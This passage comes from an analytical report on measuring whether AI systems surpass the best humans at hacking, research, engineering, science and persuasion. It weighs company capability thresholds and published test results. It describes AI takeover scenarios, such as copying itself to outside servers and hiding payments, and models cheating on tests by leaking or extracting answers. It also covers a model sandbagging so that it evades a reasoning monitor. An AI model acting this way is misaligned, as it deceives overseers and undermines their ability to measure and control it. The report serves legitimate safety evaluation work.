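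An assessor can account for numbers, speed and cost together by giving the AI system's operator and the human team the same budget and deadline. The operator could spend the money on many cheap copies of the system or a few expensive ones, and the team could spend it on staff, equipment and AI tools.

### How often the system must succeed

Carlsmith's definition also doesn't specify a success rate. A system might produce the best attack anyone has seen on one try and fail completely on the next nine. Whether this unreliability matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt.

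*Illustration 1: repeated attempts.* Suppose a system has a 10% chance of breaking into a computer on each attempt, its attempts are independent, and it can keep trying. The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success in ten is about 65%. After fifty attempts, the chance of at least one success is more than 99%.

Suppose a plan has a hundred steps, the system gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the plan. The chance of completing it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have an even chance, the system would have to get each step right about 99.3% of the time.

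The system in the first illustration will probably succeed in the end despite failing nine times out of ten, while the one in the second will probably fail even though it almost never makes a mistake.

Some ways of seeking power allow many attempts and need only a few to succeed. Fraudulent messages take little effort to send, and the sender needs only a few replies. A hacker can scan thousands of servers for one that is unpatched. An AI system could approach many people for help and need only one to agree. For such tasks, requiring reliable performance would set the bar too high.

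A secret plan to gain lasting independence would depend on many steps all succeeding. A system might have to copy itself to outside servers, pay for them, conceal the payments, keep its human allies loyal and behave normally at work throughout. One suspicious invoice could expose the plan. For such a plan, an assessor who looked only at the system's best performance would set the bar too low.

Few real cases match either illustration exactly. A failed break-in can alert the defenders. If each failure in the first illustration had a 20% chance of alerting the defenders and ending the campaign, the chance of success within ten attempts would fall from 65% to about 34%. The attempts might not be independent either. Copies of one AI model share its weaknesses, so if the first copy cannot get past a particular defence, the next nine may fail for the same reason.

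A system can complete a long plan despite making mistakes if it corrects them. If the system in the second illustration noticed and fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes, the chance that any one step ruined the plan would fall to 0.1%, and the chance of finishing all hundred steps would rise to about 90%. Recovering from errors can therefore matter more than a small improvement in skill, and an assessor should test for it directly.

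Large numbers of copies help with repeated attempts but make secrecy harder. If a thousand copies each had an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. This is a problem for Karnofsky's scenario, although he doubts that scattered incidents would lead the world to stop using AI. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave more often when people can still correct them, and a serious incident might lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements. But he warns that more capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts people would detect. A fall in incidents could therefore mean that the systems had become safer, or that they had become better at avoiding attempts that people would detect.

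With these choices made, a bar for hacking might be: "Given $1 million, a month and no human help, the system gains control of a well-defended company's network in at least 10 of 20 trials, and does so more often than the best available team of ten with the same budget and current tools." The figures are invented, and another assessor could reasonably choose others. But two people judging whether a system had met this bar would at least be applying the same standard.

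### The bars that companies use

AI companies have written thresholds of their own, and most of these do not require a system to outperform the best humans. OpenAI sets two levels in each of the three areas that it tracks. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and the company requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and the company requires safeguards even while it is still developing the model. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework gives these definitions:

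| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or, with suitable equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
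| AI self-improvement | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research-scientist agent, or produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months |

Only one definition in the table contains the word "superhuman", and it leaves unclear whether the agent must surpass one scientist or a whole laboratory. The others are based on uplift, a specified feat or an effect on the pace of research.

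#### Uplift

The High level for biology measures uplift, so a model could reach it by explaining known methods clearly to a beginner, even if it knew less than a good specialist. Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold for known biological threats also measured uplift. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold likewise concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with new ones.

Uplift bars are suited to assessing misuse risk, because many more people would like to cause a disaster than know how to do it. They also give an early warning, since a model can help beginners long before it surpasses experts. But they are little help in judging whether a system could gain power against the wishes of the people around it, because they measure what the model can do with a willing user who carries out the steps it cannot.

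OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, comparing novices who use the model with novices who have the tools of 2021. This prevents the bar from rising each time a new AI tool comes out. If the company compared each model with the one before, it could release a series of small improvements that together made a weapon much easier to build, without any single release reaching the threshold. Grace's moving comparison is better for a contest between an AI system and its opponents, though, because defenders will have current tools.

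#### Feats

The Critical level for cybersecurity is defined by what a model can do, regardless of who else can do it. Skilled people already find unknown flaws, but few if any could exploit them across many well-defended systems, so the bar is probably above the best individual hacker. The level also resembles Carlsmith's requirement that a system do a task almost entirely without people. Another advantage is that assessors don't have to recruit the world's best hackers for a comparison.

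When OpenAI applied this level to its Astra model in September 2026, the company's *Path to Astra* described the level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person "guiding each step". Taken literally, this would allow a person to guide some of the steps, which "without human intervention" would not. OpenAI may simply have been using plain language for a general audience, but the difference could change the result of a test.

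The company must also decide how sure it has to be. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical capabilities. Three weeks later it said it believed Astra met the threshold. A "cannot rule out" standard is safer if tests are likely to underestimate a model, but it will sometimes impose costly precautions on a model that falls short of the bar.

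#### Effects on research

OpenAI's self-improvement levels mainly measure how much a model changes the company's own research. This kind of bar automatically reflects numbers, speed and cost, because thousands of cheap assistants could transform research even if none of them were brilliant. Anthropic's threshold for AI research also concerns how much AI speeds up progress.

Effects take time to appear. OpenAI's example is a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, that takes only four weeks. If "several months" means three, the company could go through about three such generations before it met this part of the definition. OpenAI calls this part a lagging indicator and treats the superhuman research agent as the leading one. The cause of a speedup can also be hard to identify, since the company may have bought more computers or hired better staff.

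#### Superiority to the best humans

These bars all serve somewhat different purposes from Carlsmith's. A comparison with the best humans that accounts for teams and budgets shows whether people could keep up with a system if it acted against them. It would miss a model that helped thousands of amateurs but could not match an expert. It could also give too little warning to a company that needs months to build safeguards. Uplift bars would catch the model that helped amateurs, but could overlook a system that was excellent at business or strategy and caused no obvious harm. A company worried about both misuse and loss of control would need both kinds of bar.

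### How well the company thresholds work

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent assessment of the April 2025 framework, raises moderate concerns about the thresholds, especially those for cybersecurity. It says that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. If so, a model that was dangerously skilled at AI research could avoid those safeguards as long as its hacking ability stayed below the cybersecurity threshold. This would be a serious gap for anyone concerned with misaligned power-seeking, since AI research may be a quick way to gain other skills.

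The assessment also points out that the framework gives little information about the tests themselves, and that OpenAI had yet to work out its response to Critical capabilities. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so a small change in a definition could decide whether development stops.

OpenAI's first version also had a Critical level for persuasion. According to thezvi, a model would have reached it if it could produce content that convinced almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their interests. No human can do this, so the bar was stricter than Carlsmith's. A system could be far better than every professional campaigner and still fail to persuade most people. The threshold that OpenAI removed when it dropped the category was therefore one that a model could have stayed below while gaining a great deal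 of political influence.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In a September update, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened their definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. It also extended its formal safety reviews to cover large-scale internal use of models that reach its levels for machine-learning research. That change suits a threshold about power, because a system that could speed up AI research might do most of its work before the public used it.

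OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approach or cross the thresholds in it. Much of the document dates back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Revising a threshold is reasonable when the old wording is vague or the world has changed. But a company that revises a threshold just as its models reach it has an obvious interest in the result, so it should publish the old and new definitions together and report how its current models perform against each.

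### Limits relative to people

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed a different sort of bar, with limits on how smart AI systems become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and human capabilities grew. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor their models.

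This proposal brings back the comparison with humans that most company thresholds leave out. It also allows for Grace's point that people become more capable as their tools improve. But its main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. The essay calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes using it alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures general ability, so it cannot show by itself whether a model is better at hacking than at other tasks.

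Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same score could therefore have very different abilities. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because the company calculates them from its own internal code.

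Diario TI also reports that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen if a laboratory broke it. On the same day, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a proposal that gives more of this work to the state. Public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or release. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. An outside examiner with the power to stop a release would need a bar precise enough to defend if a company disputed the result.

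## Measuring skill at hacking, research and engineering

Hacking, research and engineering are the easiest power-granting domains to test, because someone can usually check the result directly. For example, a tester can see whether a program runs or whether an attacker got the password. Researchers have published many results, but few tests compare AI models with the best humans. Most compare a model with earlier models, a pass mark the testers chose, or an estimate of how long a competent professional would need.

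### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before release, runs two kinds of hacking test. In narrow tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a single self-contained system. In cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, it must carry out a long, multi-step attack.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how the institute estimates the time a cyber expert would need for each narrow task. The institute combines these estimates with a model's success rates to calculate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the 80% horizon of the leading models had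 doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or just under threefold growth a year.

The institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. By May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The narrow tasks could therefore no longer show how much better one leading model was than another. They also could not show that a model was better than the best hackers, because the institute believes an expert could complete every task with enough time.

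The cyber ranges are closer to a real attack. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones (Computing, *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*). In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. These results show that a model can sustain a long attack, but the networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

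#### A harder network

On 1 December 2026 the institute announced results from a range called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. The models had to find one themselves and take control of the part that held the company's research.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, after an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that models solved it the first time it was used.

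Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Rather like researchers, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

The example hacking bar given earlier allowed a system $1 million and a month, and required it to succeed in at least half of its trials and outperform a well-equipped human team. GPT-6.2 Astra far exceeded the required success rate, and $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs at its median cost. But Zero Energy did not test the rest of the bar. Its main comparison was with an older model rather than a human team. The range also had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. The testers had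 turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's set-up made internal systems easier to reach than intended.

The institute nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or a larger budget might improve the models' performance. That is reasonable for this kind of task, but the models might do worse against a real company with people watching the network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. But he does not think the test proves that they could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

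#### The evidence behind the Critical level

In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. One piece of evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Some of this score may have come from memory. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

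OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39% on the rebuilt test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on an Italian website. Memory may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during this test, so at least some of its skill did not depend on published examples.

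Trials on real software are more persuasive. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and supervised it without being allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had built an attack that broke out of a widely used browser and ran code on the computer, although the experts later found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, it got from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

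Probably few individuals could do both pieces of work this quickly, but Astra with 64 helpers is better compared with a team. OpenAI did not include a human comparison in these trials, and the Critical level does not require one. The level requires success against many well-defended systems or new kinds of attack, while the trials covered only one browser and one operating system. The company's conclusion therefore relies partly on judgement about what Astra could do against other systems.

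Irregular, a security company, tested Astra separately. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

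This seems to conflict with OpenAI's trials, where Astra broke into software that the company calls hardened. OpenAI and Irregular may have defined "hardened" differently, or given Astra different amounts of time and help. In Irregular's smaller challenges, Astra passed every test of finding and exploiting flaws but only 52% of the evasion tests, almost the same percentage as Sol. A model that is much better at breaking in than at avoiding detection would probably do worse against active defenders than its results on unguarded networks suggest.

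Real-world evidence suggests that AI can already do a greater volume of work than people managed before. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that new models abruptly increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, although people used the models, so not all of the work was automatic. The leading models are probably better than most professional hackers at finding and exploiting flaws, and much cheaper. Published tests do not show that they surpass the best human teams in a complete attack on a defended organisation.

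### Software engineering

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, developed the time horizon to measure how well they complete long tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise as they completed tasks, then estimated the task length at which each model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take such a person two hours, though the model may finish in minutes.

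The length of task a system can complete depends heavily on the required success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The 50% figure is more useful for judging attempts that a system can easily repeat. Even 80% would be too lenient for a secret plan in which every step has to work.

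By early 2026 METR's tests were close to the limit of what they could measure. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact number literally. METR had few very long tasks, it had often guessed how long they would take people, and the best models were solving nearly all its tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

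Cheating also complicates measurement. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it hid code in its submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected these attempts and whether it counted them. A stolen answer is a failure in an assessment of ordinary software skill, but it is also some evidence of skill at hacking.

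Even an accurate time horizon would not show that a model is better than the best engineers. METR timed people with relevant expertise, who may not be the best in their field. If the best engineers work twice as fast, a task that took METR's participants 12 hours would take them six. The tasks are also meant to be possible for people, so completing all of them would show only that a model can finish tasks that people can. To show that the model was better, METR would also need to compare the speed, cost or quality of the work.

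Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizons greatly overstate what AI can do on messy real tasks. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He suggests that test designers favour tasks with a clear right answer because a computer can mark them.

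His objection is strongest against people who use METR's chart to forecast when AI will do projects that take months or years. It is weaker evidence of what a model could do at its best, because staff may give AI vague instructions or tasks that depend on knowledge the model lacks. His critique also makes little use of data from Anthropic, which has released less detail. But a system seeking power would also face vague problems, so an assessor should give real work more weight than a clean test where both are available.

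### AI research

OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra did not reach even the High level for AI self-improvement. In one test, the company gave it 41 real bugs from internal research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and Astra solved 78% of them. Tests rarely compare a model with people who are among the best in the field, as this one does. The comparison is slightly biased against Astra, because the set includes only bugs that the researchers eventually fixed and leaves out any that they could not fix but Astra might have.

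Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. By August 2026 this share was 26%, up from less than 1% in February. Yet in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published in September, the company found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress due to AI.

These findings are compatible. If a project takes 100 days and AI does 26 days of the work instantly, the project still takes 74 days, which is about 1.35 times as fast (100 ÷ 74). To double the speed, AI would have to remove 50 days. This example is too simple, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and staff can use the time they save for something else. The index itself is limited because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

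A newer estimate is higher. METR had access to internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026, including results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

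If progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is just short of a doubling, but a doubling is within the range of uncertainty. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the Opus 5.5 system card had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times only six weeks earlier. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He also quotes Cotra, who thinks, based on the report, that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

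Outsiders cannot verify much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR also warns that its index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic employees gave much higher figures, up to 12 times for their own work, but METR considered these very weak evidence.

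Faster progress does not show that Claude is a better researcher than the people who use it. Staff told METR that research was advancing mainly with the help of AI rather than through fully autonomous contributions. Such uplift does not meet Carlsmith's condition. It may bring a fully autonomous system sooner, which matters for forecasting, but it does not show that one already exists.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested autonomy more directly. It gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers and compared the results with what the human authors wanted. The agents did all the engineering, but the human authors rejected both papers the agents produced. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may be especially demanding about their own questions. Still, the result suggests that an agent can be good at running experiments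 without being good at deciding which ones matter or what they show. If so, tests of engineering alone will make AI look closer to the best researchers than it is.

### Mathematics

Mathematics brings little power by itself, but much of the reasoning in science and engineering uses it, and answers are easy to check. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%.

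This is probably a better score than almost any mathematician could get alone, because the problems need specialised knowledge from different fields. But the test only includes problems whose answers someone already knew. A mathematician who could solve only a few Tier 4 problems might also be much better than the model at noticing which new questions are worth asking.

Open problems avoid part of this difficulty because nobody has an answer to copy. Epoch's Erdős set contains 68 such problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget. In one sense it did better than every human mathematician on those two, though some problems on such lists have had little attention.

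The 68 Erdős problems were all unsolved when Epoch chose them, so solving 2 is not a sign of weakness beside the 98%. People have solved many of Erdős's other problems, and the set leaves out this easier work by design. Together, the two results suggest that Astra is excellent at hard questions with known answers and occasionally goes beyond existing knowledge. They do not show that it could direct a programme of mathematical research better than the best people.

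### Laboratory science

Biology has the most direct comparisons with human experts, but most of them test how well models answer questions. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. The 36 virology specialists averaged 22%, and OpenAI set the pass mark at 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of their scores. Astra scored 56%. It also scored 48% on a similar test based on unpublished laboratory procedures, where the pass mark was 36%, based on the scores of 12 experts.

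On a third test, which used published procedures, Astra scored 41%, below the 54% benchmark drawn from 19 experienced scientists. On the tests where Astra did better than the benchmark, OpenAI had compared it with an expert at the 80th percentile rather than the best expert. In a group of 12, that is roughly the second- or third-best person. Small groups also may not include any of the field's leading specialists.

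OpenAI uses different tests for its Critical level in biology. In these tests, a model predicts the results of experiments, such as how a small change to a protein would affect its function. Some of the tests use unpublished data. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four current tests. Three of the thresholds were based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts about what score would be worrying. Those three are estimates of danger, so an assessor cannot use them to tell whether Astra predicts better or worse than a leading biologist.

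Answering questions about an experiment is also easier to test than carrying one out. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a laboratory trial with 153 novices, using AI models from mid-2025. They found no significant difference on the main measure between novices with and without the models. Stronger models may help more, and a trial can miss a small effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that good answers lead to good laboratory work.

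Other work by AISI had a different result. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. A novice with a good plan may still contaminate a sample or not notice that a step has gone wrong.

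Both studies concern uplift, so neither could show that an AI system is better than the best scientists. To test that, researchers would have to give a system and a leading laboratory the same research goal, budget and equipment, then compare their discoveries. The system would need robots or technicians to do the physical work, and the trial could take years. Existing results support only the narrower conclusion that some models can answer certain practical questions better than most of the experts who were asked.

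### How the tests can mislead

A model's score depends partly on how the tester runs the test. AISI limits each narrow hacking task to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over time. Without this limit, recent models solve so many of the tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and expects that recent models would do better with more. Poor instructions or missing tools can also lower a score, and testers often have little time to fix them. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

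Refusals can also hide skill. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong and 90% if they counted as right. The pass mark was 80%, so whether the model passed depended on how refusals were counted. Its knowledge was probably somewhere between the two scores. For dangerous subjects, testing a version of the model without the usual refusals gives a better measure.

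A model might also do badly on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI then told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. These trials show that Astra can hide its skill when told to, but they don't show that it chose to do so in other tests. Bengio and colleagues call for research into tests that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested.

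Other errors make a model look more skilled than it is. The most common may be testing mostly on tasks that a computer can mark. These tasks have a clear goal and give quick feedback, while much valuable research begins with neither. Naam's evidence on everyday work and the rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study both suggest that the difference is large.

Leaked answers can also inflate scores. A model may have read a problem or its solution during training, as Astra probably had with some of the flaws in ExploitBench. A model may also find clues in the test itself. OpenAI did not tell models how many options were correct in a biology test it has since retired, but some early versions of Astra worked out the number from a variable name in the test software.

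Models score higher on hacking tests when targets are undefended, because their mistakes have no consequences. Tests of business or strategy could have the same problem, because a plan may work in a simulation only if nobody responds to it. A higher score can reflect an easier test rather than greater skill. Testers could reduce this error by adding defenders with current tools, and the institute has said it is developing ranges with active defences.

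Even a clean test may reveal little about how much a model has improved. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. A rise from 50% to 60% might be trivial on one test, while on another it might mean that a model can carry out a new kind of attack. An assessor applying a threshold needs to know whether a model has passed a particular level of skill, which its rank among other models does not show.

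If a model fails a test, the assessor should check for weak tools, tight budgets, refusals and deliberate failure before deciding that the model is below the threshold. If it passes, the assessor should check for leaked answers, missing defenders and tasks that are unusually easy to mark. Some tests have both kinds of problem. Zero Energy, for example, may understate what the Astra models could do with better tools while overstating their chance of success against a real company.

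### Evidence in each domain

| Domain | Best evidence | Human comparison | Better than the best humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated network in 12 of 12 runs; GPT-6 Astra exploited unknown flaws in a real browser and operating system | Mostly older models; human times for narrow tasks were partly measured and mostly estimated | Not shown for whole attacks on defended targets, though probably better than most professionals at finding and exploiting flaws |
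| Software engineering | Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 | People with relevant expertise; many times for the longest tasks were guesses | Not shown, and current time horizons could not show it |
| AI research | Anthropic's progress roughly doubled, mostly because of AI; Astra solved 78% of 41 research bugs | Researchers who had fixed all the bugs; authors who rejected two AI-written papers | Not shown; the evidence is mainly of uplift |
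| Mathematics | Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and solved 2 of 68 open Erdős problems | An answer key for Tier 4; no known human solutions for the Erdős set | On a few individual problems, but not shown for mathematical research as a whole |
| Laboratory science | Astra passed two of three question tests with marks set from individual experts' scores; a trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models | Measured scores from groups of 12 to 36 experts; novices without AI | Not shown; better than most of the tested experts at some questions |

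## Measuring skill at persuasion and strategy

A tester can run a program to see whether it works, but cannot check a speech or a plan in the same way, because its success depends on how listeners or rivals respond. Results can also take a long time. A volunteer may talk to a voter months before an election, and a company may need years to find out whether its strategy was sound.

Luck also makes skill harder to measure. A strategist who wins 55% of contests against a weaker opponent would still finish behind in a series of 21 almost a third of the time. Over 401 contests, the better strategist would finish ahead about 98% of the time, but no general fights enough wars for such a test. Researchers therefore rely on tasks they can repeat many times, such as short conversations and forecasts of events in the next few months.

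### Changing people's opinions

By 2025 there was good evidence that AI could change people's minds, but little that it could do so better than an expert. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found that conversations with AI could shift voters' preferences. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2025) compared AI with online crowd workers and suggested that it was roughly as persuasive or more so. But crowd workers are ordinary people earning a small fee, so outperforming them is little evidence that AI can match the best human persuaders.

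Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made the comparison with experts. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, and published their plans before collecting the data. The first three experiments were about opinions and worked as follows:

1. A participant rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100.
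2. Software matched the participant at random with an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.
3. The pair exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes.
4. The participant rated the position again.

The researchers recruited several groups of human persuaders and gave most of them strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters also voted on which positions to argue and were paid for about eight hours of research. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

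| Human persuaders | Who they were | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
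| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after training against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, AI persuaded 48% to support it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. In the main analysis, no individual human matched the AI average. The best was a coached debater whose estimated effect was 9.9 points, four points below the AI average.

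In two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their results improved by only one point, which could have been chance.

#### Why AI did better

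The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more such claims changed opinions more. This agrees with a 2025 study in *Science* by Hackenburg and other colleagues, which found that supplying information was the most effective approach for AI.

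Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. A persuader that made up its facts might therefore be almost as convincing as one that didn't, at least in a short chat with a stranger.

An assessor should still count an advantage that comes from speed, because nobody would slow the system down outside an experiment. But the experiment also slowed the humans, who could not paste in prepared text and had to write each message during the conversation. A human team with a library of facts, or with its own AI to draft replies, would probably have done much better. The result shows that AI can beat excellent individuals working without AI, but not that it can beat the kind of well-equipped team used for comparison in the earlier example of a hacking threshold.

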